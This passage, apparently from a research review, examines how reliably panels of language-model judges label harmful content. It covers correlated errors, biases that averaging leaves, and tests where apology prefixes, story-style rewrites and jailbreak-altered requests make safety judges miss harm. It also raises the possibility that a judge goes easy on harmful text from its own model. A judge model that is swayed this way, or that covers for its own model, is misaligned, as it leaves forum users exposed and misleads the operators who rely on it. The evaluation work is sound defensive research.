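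The formula is exact for the variance of an average score, but only a rough guide to how often a majority is wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a model in which voters may follow an opinion leader. Suppose every judge errs on 10% of posts when judging alone, and each follower independently copies the leader half the time. The followers' errors correlate at only 0.25, so the formula gives up to four effective votes. But when the leader is wrong, each follower is right only 45% of the time (0.5 × 0.9), so most of a large panel will be wrong too. A large panel therefore errs on about 10% of posts, no better than one judge, while the earlier copying panel, with at most two effective votes, errs on 5%. If the followers copy less than 44% of the time, a large panel's error rate no longer levels off at 10%. In a deliberating panel, a judge whose verdict the others read first could become such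 a leader.

*Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a paper on language models that predict share prices, points out that even in a panel of three, the accuracy of the majority depends on how often all three voters are right together, as well as on individual accuracy and pairwise correlation. If each judge errs on 10% of posts and every pair has an error correlation of 0.5, the majority can err on anything from 5.5% to 14.5% of posts. Its error rate is lowest when mistakes tend to hit all three judges at once, because the same number of individual errors then produces fewer wrong majorities, and highest when mistakes usually hit exactly two. *Unanimously Bullish* proves that under one common model of correlated voters, accuracy falls steadily as correlation rises, from the value for independent voters to that of a single voter. That model excludes the 14.5% case, and an operator would need labelled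 posts to know whether the model fits a given panel.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, argues for directly measuring how often all the models are wrong about the same item. No vote can recover the right answer on such an item, however it weights the judges, because no judge gave that answer. In the copying panel, all nine judges are wrong on 5% of posts, so any rule that picks one of their verdicts is right on at most 95%. Chen also proves that for three or more models, pairwise correlations can't determine how often all of them are wrong together. In the example of three judges with a correlation of 0.5, that rate could be as low as 1% or as high as 5.5%.

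### Biases that averaging leaves in place

The effective number of votes measures variance, and a panel can have very little variance and still be wrong. Arbuzov divides an evaluator's error into noise, which changes with every judgment, and bias, which stays the same. Some of the bias is common to all evaluators, and the rest varies between them. In the group of twelve, averaging reduces the noise to 0.29 of one evaluator's but removes hardly any of the varying bias, because those biases are so similar. It doesn't reduce the common bias at all. The group's scores are therefore much steadier than one evaluator's but nearly as biased.

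A bias that all judges share can also leave the error correlation at zero, because correlation measures only whether errors rise and fall together around their own averages. Suppose nine judges all score every post two points too high on a ten-point scale, and their remaining errors are independent. The formula gives nine effective votes, but the panel's average is still two points too high.

A test made up entirely of examples of a new harm can have a similar problem. If every judge labels every example "benign", their errors don't vary, so the correlation between them is undefined (zero divided by zero). A mixed test would work better. For instance, if the judges overreact to the word "secret", a labelled set of posts with and without the word will show their errors rising together.

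### Why a panel's outputs can't reveal a shared error

All of these calculations use the judges' errors, which an operator can compute only with correct labels. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that an analyst cannot find a shared error from the scores alone.

Leaving aside each judge's general strictness, write judge j's score for a post as the true harm plus an error:

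score_j = q + e_j

Now choose any quantity h, which can differ from post to post but averages zero across them. Add it to the true harm and subtract it from every judge's error:

(q + h) + (e_j − h) = q + e_j = score_j

Every score is the same as before, and so is the difference between any two judges, because h cancels when one error is subtracted from the other. But the panel's average error has changed by h on each post. So many possible versions of the truth, each with its own shared error, fit any set of scores equally well.

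For example, three judges rate the harm in four chatbot messages from 0 to 10, and h is 0, −5, +5 and 0.

| Chatbot's message | Scores from A, B, C | True harm if the panel is right on average | Errors in that case | True harm if all judges react to "secret" | Errors in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep us a secret from your family." | 8, 7, 9 | 8 | 0, −1, +1 | 8 | 0, −1, +1 |
| "Keep your sister's party a secret until Friday." | 8, 7, 6 | 7 | +1, 0, −1 | 2 | +6, +5, +4 |
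| "Your family doesn't need to hear about us." | 2, 4, 3 | 3 | −1, +1, 0 | 8 | −6, −4, −5 |
| "Tell your family how you have been feeling." | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0, 0, 0 |

A person who knows that surprise parties are harmless can see that the judges are reacting to the word "secret". A program that had only the twelve scores couldn't tell the two cases apart, and adding more judges that react to the same word wouldn't help.

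Yes-or-no verdicts have the same problem. Suppose half of all posts are harmful and judges err equally often on harmful and benign ones. The three judges from the copying example, who each err on 10% of posts, would produce each pattern of votes exactly as often as three independent judges who each err on 4.7%. An analyst who assumed independence would estimate that the majority errs on 0.65% of posts, but it errs on 6.4%.

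Disagreement is therefore a poor warning sign of error. Afrin and Shihab split each judge's error into a part c that all judges share and a part u of the judge's own. For J judges, the variance of the average error is Var(c) + Var(u)/J, while the expected disagreement is Var(u) × (J − 1)/J, which doesn't depend on c. If three judges' shared error has variance 9 and their own errors have variance 1, their expected disagreement is 0.67 and their average has an error variance of 9.3. If they instead have no shared error and their own errors have variance 9, expected disagreement rises to 6, but the error variance of their average falls to 3.

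The proof leaves two options, an anchor (such as human ratings or a checkable fact) or an added assumption. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) adds an assumption. Its method separates the patterns that judges' scores share and, by default, treats the strongest as true quality and the weaker ones as bias. Zhao and colleagues report up to 26.8% less error than other ways of combining scores on 12 public benchmarks, so the assumption is often useful, but it could be backwards for a new harm. In the four messages above, the strongest shared pattern is a high score for the word "secret", and a program with this assumption would treat that pattern as harm. For cases where the assumption may fail, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items as an anchor.

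*VoirDire* (2026) gets its outside information by editing something in the input that should not affect the verdict and measuring how the judges' scores change. This can expose a shared reaction to, say, length or tone without any human ratings. Someone still has to know that the edit is irrelevant, which is harder for a new harm. For example, replacing "secret" with "private" might change only the wording, or it might change what the chatbot is asking for.

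### What robust aggregation guarantees

Another possible remedy is to stop averaging the scores, since Acharya and colleagues prove that one corrupted judge can pull a plain average arbitrarily far off. Their method, RoPoLL, uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' scores. With a single score per judge, this is the ordinary median. If two judges score a post 8 and 7, and the software records a third judge's refusal to answer as 0, the average drops to 5 but the median is 7.

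Acharya and colleagues prove a limit on how far the geometric median can be from the true score, whatever the corrupted judges return. The limit is the normal scatter of the sound judges' scores multiplied by a factor, which is about 1.1 if 30% of the scores fall outside that scatter and grows without bound as the share approaches half. A larger panel makes the result more likely to stay within the limit but doesn't lower the limit.

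The guarantee is weak for small panels. With three independent judges, the probability that the theorem guarantees is at most 31%. With correlated judges, it is above zero only if the panel has more than four effective members. The correlations that the team measured for this purpose were about 0.5, which limits any panel to roughly two effective members. The paper's own formula therefore guarantees nothing for its three-judge panels, although the paper calls the guarantee non-trivial for them.

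The experiments are better evidence. When the team replaced 30% of individual scores with random extremes, a panel of three small models had a typical error of 1.18 points on a scale from 0 to 4 with the geometric median, compared with 1.45 with the average.

Neither the theorem nor the experiments cover a fault common to all judges. The proof assumes that sound judges are right on average and that fewer than half of the judges are corrupted. If every judge adds five points for the word "secret", no sound majority remains, and the median rises by five points along with the average. Acharya and colleagues note that once most judges are corrupted, their scores could be consistent with any true value, so no method could recover the real one. Robust aggregation is still worth using against crashes, refusals and one badly biased model, because it takes almost no computation.

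### When people dispute the correct label

Condorcet's theorem assumes that one option is correct, whatever the voters think. Dietrich and Spiekermann answer the objection that political choices often have no correct option by saying that this depends partly on the question. Asking British voters whether they "prefer" to stay in the European Union collects preferences, while whether membership is "better for the UK" at least sounds like a question of fact. Asking about a named population makes a similar change. Whether most of the forum's moderators would call a post a violation has an answer, even if their vote would be close.

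Until someone makes that choice, the error correlation isn't well defined, because nobody can say which verdicts are errors. Suppose 80 of 100 posts are clear and 20 are disputed. Nine judges each err independently on 10% of the clear posts, and all nine call the disputed posts "harmful". If the reference label for the disputed posts is "benign", the judges' errors correlate at 0.64 and the panel is worth 1.5 votes. If it is "harmful", the correlation is 0.02 and the panel is worth 7.7 votes. The judges' verdicts are identical in both cases. If just one or two human raters changed their minds on each disputed post, the majority label could flip and move the panel from one figure to the other.

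Mistakes in the reference labels also distort the correlation. Afrin and Shihab show that random error in a reference looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges, because every judge is scored against the same faulty label. Suppose nine judges and the reference each mislabel 10% of posts, all independently. Measured against that reference, the judges' errors would appear to correlate at 0.39 and the panel to be worth 2.2 votes instead of nine. A second, independent reference can correct for this under certain conditions.

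An operator with no reference labels can still calculate how strongly the judges' votes correlate, but shared correct answers raise that correlation just as shared mistakes do. If half the posts are harmful, two independent judges who are each right 90% of the time have votes that correlate at 0.64, because both tend to find the right answer. Two perfect judges would have a vote correlation of 1, and so would two copies of a judge that is usually wrong. Choosing judges whose votes correlate weakly doesn't solve this, because a judge that guesses at random has a vote correlation of zero with every other judge. *SLMJury* (2026) points out that choosing judges whose errors don't overlap requires knowing which items each judge gets wrong, which an operator can't know once the panel is labelling new content.

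## Benchmark measurements: how often models make the same mistakes

Researchers have mostly counted shared errors on exam questions, language exercises and product listings, where the correct labels are known. Their results show how far the errors of models in real panels are from being independent, but the exact figures may not apply when panels label harms.

### Nine judges and 100 human labels per item

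For *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli of Apple tested nine models from seven families (groups of related models from one developer). The main task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, such as "The shop closes at five" and "The shop is open at six", and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli used the majority label as the correct answer. He sampled 1,000 items from each of three collections, with equal shares of low, medium and high human disagreement.

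On the first collection, MNLI, the judges were individually wrong on 28% to 36% of items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones, according to the formula for effective votes. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. When Kohli simulated nine judges with the same individual error patterns but independent votes, the majority was right about 94% of the time.

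The simulation accounted for differences in item difficulty, measured by human disagreement. These differences explained only 6.8% of the gap between 72% and 94%. Difficulty could explain more of the gap if some items are easy for people but hard for every model, but the vote would be just as wrong on those items.

The judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. Judges whose errors were independent would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Unanimous votes were still more reliable than split votes, where the majority was wrong 37% of the time. An operator who sent every split vote to human reviewers would have caught about 90% of the panel's errors, but the reviewers would have had to read 68% of the items.

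Some of these "errors" are debatable. All nine judges missed the reference label on 51 items, and 36 of those were in the third of the sample on which people disagreed most. But disputed labels can't explain the whole result. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

Kohli repeated the analysis on two more inference collections and on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two chatbot answers.

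| Collection | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best member | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Adding judges or using more complex voting methods helped little. Five judges were worth 1.96 independent votes on average, and four more added only 0.22. On MNLI, weighting the judges by their accuracy raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%. A method that also used the correlations between judges raised accuracy by 1.4 points on RewardBench but lowered it by 2.5 points on AlphaNLI.

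People did better than the models on the three inference collections, where Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. This implies an error correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. The estimate draws each label at random from the 100 available, which treats annotators as interchangeable. Ten particular people with similar backgrounds might share more errors. The reference label also came from the same 100 people, which may bias the estimate in their favour.

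Operators often ask a judge to explain its verdict, as the forum does with the companion-chatbot screenshot. When Kohli had the judges write out their reasoning on MNLI, their error correlation rose to 0.456, and the panel's effective votes fell to 1.94 and its accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli suggests, but didn't test, that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors. Rewording the prompt, reversing the label order or adding some randomness to the output left the panel at 2.15 to 2.17 effective votes. All nine judges received the same change in each of these tests, so the results don't show what happens when each judge gets a different prompt.

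All four tasks involve inference or preference, and none requires judging whether content is harmful. The correlation could be higher for harm labels if developers train their models on similar safety rules, or lower if their policies differ.

### Which models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) also found that models often make the same mistakes, in a much larger set of models. Their paper, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's with 349 models and Helm with 71. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both had answered wrongly and counted how often both had picked the same wrong option. The average was 60% on Helm, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%, and 42% on Hugging Face's leaderboard, where random choice would give 13%.

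Models from the same company matched more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 on Helm. A shared architecture added 7.6 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard, the only one that listed architectures. On Helm, when both models were wrong, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy. An operator who picks the strongest model from each company may therefore get less variety than expected from using different companies.

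Faulty answer keys could explain part of the accuracy effect, because they make shared correct answers look like shared errors. But Kohli found a similar pattern with human reference labels. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while pairs from the same company averaged about 0.44. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 independent votes, compared with an average of 2.09 for groups of seven drawn from the nine judges.

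Models with different brand names can also be closely related. Kim and colleagues found that text-unicorn, a Google model, and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models.

Model family matters more in some other tests. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images, and found an average error correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between families. The 17 models were equivalent to 2.86 independent voters, by a slightly different calculation from Kohli's.

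In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option legal questions. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a majority vote can't pick out that model when most of the others choose the same wrong option.

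Some of the shared errors came from flaws in the questions. Two of the hardest were about a government resolution that the prompt didn't include, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer, and found that the strongest models clustered together regardless of which company made them. This clustering is weaker evidence of shared mistakes, because agreement includes shared correct answers. Two models that score 0.905 and 0.869 must give the same answer to at least 77% of the questions, even if they never make the same mistake.

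Rates of matching wrong answers are also of little use with only two labels. If two judges both mislabel a harmful post, both have called it benign, so their wrong answers always match. The relevant measure for a harm panel is how often two judges are wrong about the same post.

### Why accuracy can matter more than diversity

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models from five families judge whether claims such as "Fifty-one is larger than fifty-two" were true. They counted how often two models accepted the same false claim, which is comparable to two harm judges missing the same harmful post.

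Suppose the two judges accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ. The probability that both accept a false claim is

P(both err) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance if the errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Greater diversity reduces only the second term, while greater accuracy usually reduces both. The following invented error rates illustrate the difference.

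| Judge 1 accepts | Judge 2 accepts | Error correlation | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of false claims | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 15% | 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% |
| 20% | 26% | 0.26 | 9.8% |

Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 removes 1.6 percentage points of joint error, while lowering each judge's error rate from 20% to 15% removes 3 points with the correlation unchanged. In the last row, the first judge's partner is less similar to it but also less accurate, and the benefit of diversity disappears.

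Gorbett and colleagues found about the same pattern in real models. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one cut the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so model family is a poor basis for choosing pairs.

These figures come from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. Results for written verdicts could differ. With a second kind of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 but joint acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Two of the five families contributed only one model each, so these two models could appear only in cross-family pairs. They were also less accurate than average. Without them, joint acceptance was 8.4% for both same-family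 and cross-family pairs.

The team also compared the probes with the models' own yes-or-no outputs, after adjusting the outputs to accept as many claims as the probes. Joint acceptance of false claims was 13.3% for the outputs and 9.1% for the first kind of probe. The probes' advantage came from greater accuracy, since their errors were no less correlated (0.28, against 0.25 for the outputs). The comparison is somewhat uneven because the probes were trained on labelled examples and the outputs involved no such training.

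For an operator, this means that a second judge's error rate deserves at least as much attention as its developer.

### When a panel beats a single judge

Verga and colleagues' 2024 results look like a counterexample, because their panel of three small models agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-4 did. On Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset, the panel's kappa was 0.763 and GPT-4's was 0.627. The panel also cost seven to eight times less to run. When the judges ranked chatbots, the panel's ranking had a correlation of 0.917 with the public's, compared with 0.883 for its two best members and 0.817 for GPT-4.

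Much of GPT-4's deficit on Natural Questions came from its prompt. Adding an instruction not to "overthink" raised its kappa to 0.725. Claude Haiku, one of the small models in the panel, still scored higher on its own, at 0.749.

The outcome depends heavily on the comparison. In a further test at Amazon, *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven models with three prompts each to check product attributes, such as whether a listing supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. In the table below, the averages for the first three panels are calculated from their members' published scores.

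| Panel | Measure | Panel | Average member | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verga and colleagues, three judges, Natural Questions | kappa | 0.763 | 0.736 | 0.749 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, MNLI | accuracy | 72.0% | 67.5% | 71.8% |
| Manrique and colleagues, 15 models | accuracy | 84.3% | 74.6% | 90.5% |
| Scarinci and colleagues, 21 judges | accuracy | 95.2% | 88.0% | 92.1% |

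Every panel beats its average member, including the Colombian one, which did worse than four of its 15 models but better than the other 11. Results against the best member are mixed. Verga's and Kohli's findings are therefore compatible, as Kohli also notes.

The product panel's lead over its best member is hard to interpret. If the panel's majority matched the label the product generator had intended, the team accepted that label without human review. This happened for 89% of products, and the panel was counted as correct on all of them. An expert who audited 400 such cases overturned 12, all from cases where the judges had split. Scaled up, this suggests the panel was wrong on about another 2% of products, which would lower its accuracy to around 93%. The best member's accuracy would change too, because some of its apparent errors were probably correct dissents.

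Each baseline suits a different decision. The large judge is the right comparison for a company deciding whether to replace GPT-4 with cheaper models. The best member matters to someone who has enough labelled items to identify it. An operator facing a new harm usually doesn't have those items, and the best judge on an old task may not be the best on the new one. Even among Verga's three question-answering datasets, the top member changed from Haiku to Command R and back. For an operator without labels, the right comparison is the panel's average member, and by that standard a mixed panel is a sensible way to reduce the risk of choosing a poor judge. If the operator can get labels, using them to find a good judge may help more than adding more judges.

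### Judges that assess their own model's text

A language model may have written the content that a panel labels. If the companion chatbot in the screenshot runs on the same base model as the forum's judges, the judges would be assessing text much like their own.

A judge may score its own answers above other models' answers because they are better, rather than because it is biased. To measure bias, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares each judge's scores with separate "gold" judgements of quality.

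*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared how different judges treated the same answers. Judges from four open model families assessed pairs of answers from those families, in both orders, for 9,312 judgements in total. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% support, close to an even split, but the other three judges gave the same answers only 42.1%, so the Yi judge favoured them by 7.6 percentage points. All four judges favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. No judge assessed its own output, so they were favouring other models in their family.

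Familiarity with the text may partly explain the family effect. On average, a judge model assigned about twice as high a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in answers from its own family as in answers from other families. Accounting for this difference shrank the estimated family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues describe this as an association because they didn't vary the text's familiarity to test whether the verdicts changed.

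Models differ in how much they favor their own text. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for quality and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own text, two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own. In a medical test, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even when nobody told it who had written the answer, so removing the author's name is not enough to prevent this bias.

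A judge model can inflate scores even without favoring familiar text, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake itself. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, the key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the model that supplied it.

All of these studies measured the quality or correctness of answers, so they don't show that a judge is more lenient towards harmful text from its own model. That risk is plausible, because a model that would have written a similar manipulative reply might not label it as harmful. Every member of a single-model panel has the same weights, so all of them may share this leniency.

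### Copies of one model

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models for rough numerical estimates on 529 questions, collecting about 350 answers per model per question. A model's answers to a question all used the same prompt and differed only in random sampling. The errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, and those from two different models at 0.591. Thirty answers from one model were therefore equivalent to 1.10 independent answers, and averaging them typically reduced the error by just 1.7%.

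On any one question, the copies' answers scattered independently around the model's average answer, as intended, but that average was usually wrong. If the answers had scattered around the truth instead, a team of 30 would have cut the error by 74% to 79%. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, changed the teams' error by about 1% at most.

Scarinci and colleagues found that the errors of one model under two prompts correlated at 0.53, compared with 0.34 for two different models. At a correlation of 0.53, nine copies of a model with different prompts would be equivalent to 1.7 independent votes, and no number of copies could reach two. A single judge was right on 88.0% of products on average, compared with 89.9% for a panel using three prompts on the same model and 91.8% for a panel of three different models with one prompt each. The true correlations are probably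 higher, because the reference label mostly follows the panel's majority and so hides errors that most judges share.

The gap between 0.906 and 0.53 doesn't show how much varied prompts help, since one study scored numerical estimates and the other scored labels. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) tested varied prompts more directly on 50 competition mathematics problems. Voting across eight attempts with the same prompt solved 39.3 problems on average. Three mixtures of prompts solved 40, 40 and 38, which is within the normal variation between runs. The paper also reports that attempts on the same problem have negatively correlated errors, but its formula always gives −1/(N − 1) when some of the N attempts succeed and others fail, so the negative values are not evidence of independence.

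Everything else about copies is inferred from related models. The correlation of 0.67 in *Hidden Clones* and the company effect in Kim and colleagues' data concern different models with a common origin. Exact copies have more in common, so they probably share at least as many errors, but these studies don't show how many more.

None of these experiments gave copies of a model the roles of a parent, a lawyer and a psychologist and then counted their shared errors on harmful content. Such roles might lower the correlation, but Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that noisier answers from one member also lower it, without changing the shared error. An operator would need to check that the panel's accuracy had improved as well.

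## Human-checked tests of single judges on unfamiliar content

Shared mistakes do more damage when each judge makes many of them. Error rates on exam questions and product listings poorly predict how often a judge is wrong about a new harm, so researchers have compared judges' verdicts with human labels on unfamiliar content. Most of the judges they tested date from 2024, and several are guard models. Tests of the newest models from 2026 mostly cover general answers and moral questions, so they provide only indirect evidence of how well those models judge harm.

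### Order, length and tone

A sound judge should treat two versions of a reply alike if they contain the same harm. Researchers can test this by changing only the order of two replies, or only the length or tone of one, and counting how often the verdict changes.

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 general models, released between late 2023 and mid-2024, as safety judges. They used 2,303 pairs of chatbot replies on subjects such as self-harm and misinformation, and trained annotators had marked the safer reply in each pair. In one test, the judge compared a reply with a copy that opened with "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" and then gave the same content, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo favored the apologetic copy over the original by 97 percentage points, GPT-4o by 83 and Claude 3 Sonnet by 46. Command R favored the original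 by 49 points, and Command R Plus almost always called a tie.

The effect was smaller when the two replies came from different models and had real differences. Adding the apology to one model's replies then changed that model's win rate by at most 15 percentage points, while swapping the order of the replies changed it by up to 29 points. Padding a reply without adding content changed it by less than 2.5 points. An apology therefore seems to matter most when a judge has little other basis for choosing between replies, which could also happen with an unfamiliar harm.

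Agreement with human labels did not predict robustness. Llama 3 70B matched the human labels most often (71%) but favoured the apologetic copy by 66%. Command R Plus was the most robust judge, yet it tied for the lowest agreement with the human labels (62%).

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also built three juries. The best one combined Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and Command R Plus, partly because the first two had opposite order biases. Overall, it was much less sensitive than the individual judges, but apologies and order still affected its verdicts. Two of its three members favoured apologies, and a majority vote keeps a bias that most members share. The jury agreed with people 70% of the time, slightly less often than its best member did. Choosing members whose biases cancel requires measuring those biases first, and they may be different for a new harm.

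A reply's style can cause a judge to miss harm even when nobody intends it to. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 chatbot replies, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news or stories. A human annotator who did not see the original labels gave the rewritten replies almost exactly the same labels. The table shows how many of the harmful replies four guard models from 2024 missed.

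| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

The largest increase, 24 percentage points, is only 12 of 50 replies, so its exact size is uncertain. The three judges that missed more harm in stories also raised fewer false alarms on them, which suggests that a narrative style made them more lenient in general. Companion chats often read like fiction, so a forum that used one of these judges should check for this leniency.

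### Whether newer models have the same biases

Judges sometimes change their verdicts by chance. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts when Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ran the same prompts again with the randomness setting at zero. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) accounted for this by sending every original prompt twice and subtracting the rate at which verdicts changed between the two runs from the rate at which they changed after an edit. The study tested five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on pairs of general answers. Swapping the order of the two answers hardly changed these models' verdicts.

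Results are mixed on whether judges favor longer answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a length bias of at most about 0.01 for 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other. Llama 3.3 70B (+0.44, where 0 is neutral) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) strongly favored the padded answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored the shorter one (−0.12). The two papers used different tests, so their figures aren't directly comparable. An operator who plans to use one of these models could easily repeat the padding test.

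Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. These cost about a 37th as much as the 2026 language models, so they could make a large panel affordable. But all eight changed verdicts when the order of the answers changed, and rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The same prompts tended to mislead both kinds of judge, so adding a typed decision model to a panel of language models may add less independence than its different design suggests.

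*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) is the closest test to harm labelling among the newer models. It uses yes-or-no moral questions and separates the effect of the answer word from the effect of its position. For Claude Opus 5, the estimated word effect was about four times as large with reasoning switched off (−0.225) as at the maximum reasoning setting (−0.057), so a bias test on one setting may not apply to another, even for the same model. None of these newer studies tested whether an apology still makes harmful content look safer to a late-2026 model.

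### Four safety judges and 6,642 human labels

The largest human-checked test is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). Its researchers collected replies from four open models, released in 2024 and 2025, to 100 kinds of harmful request. Some requests were plain and others had been altered to get past the models' safeguards. People rated 6,642 replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted a rating of 3 or more as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and hired labellers for the rest. They reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-benign labels.

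The team then compared these labels with the verdicts of four specialised safety judges from 2024: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. The main comparison used 2,746 replies, half harmful and half benign, so random guessing would be right half the time. On average, the judges did only slightly better. Accuracy depended on which model had written the reply. On replies to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

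Making a judge stricter or more lenient would not have solved the problem. On replies from Llama 3.1 8B, the probability that JailJudge scored a random harmful reply higher than a random benign one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on how the request was written. A probability of 0.5 is no better than chance, and changing the threshold would not improve it.

The judges were often wrong on the same replies. On some kinds of request they were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong, and their average scores did not clearly match the human ratings. The researchers also measured each judge's accuracy on the replies that the other three had all misjudged. If the judges' errors were independent, this accuracy should have been about the same as elsewhere. For three of the judges, it fell from 54% to 17%, from 59% to 30% and from 51% to 23%. Adding any of these judges to a panel of the other three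 would rarely have supplied the correct verdict when all three were wrong.

The study's main limit is how it chose replies. To save labelling time, people rated only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, which left out the many obvious refusals that any judge would label correctly. People found 1,437 of the 6,642 replies harmful, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies). A judge that labels 9,000 easy replies correctly and gets 54% of 1,000 hard ones right has an overall accuracy of 95.4%. A judge can therefore be near chance on this hard set and still get the high scores reported in its original evaluation.

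The selection may also exaggerate how often the judges fail together. StrongREJECT had wrongly labeled every benign reply in the set as harmful, so each reply probably had some feature that misleads judges in general. The set contains no harmful replies that StrongREJECT missed, so the study can't show whether the other judges would have caught them.

The human raters also used a slightly different definition of harm from the one some of the judges were built to apply. Raters marked a reply as harmful if the model attempted to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked or it complied only partially and with heavy caveats. A judge with a narrower definition would disagree with the raters on such replies even if it interpreted them correctly. This could account for some of the errors, and fixing it would require agreeing on a definition before comparing labels.

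To make an easier benchmark, the researchers also tried keeping only the 41 kinds of request on which the judges were most accurate. This raised average accuracy to 70%. Such a subset is useful for comparing chatbots, but a forum can't restrict itself to posts that are easy to judge.

### New wording

Slang and coded terms change faster than models do. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, the newest being GPT-4o from 2024, on hate speech in Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. It used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that drops with both misses and false alarms. For most models, the score fell over the period on hateful posts and rose on harmless ones. The researchers suggest that models rely on older associations of words and overlook newer ones, such as the use of "gammon", originally a word for ham, as a political insult.

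But the F1 score for hateful posts also drops when such posts become rarer, because the same false-alarm rate then produces more false alarms for each correct detection. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, found no hateful posts in any year. If it labelled every post harmless, its scores imply that the hateful share of the sample fell from about 50% in 2017 to about 29% in 2022. If those shares are right, mT0-large, the paper's main example of decline, caught about 49% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged about 44% of harmless ones in both years. GPT-4o caught about 81% of hateful posts in both years, while its false-alarm rate rose from about 31% to 36%. The yearly scores are therefore weak evidence that models were worse at recognising newer hate speech.

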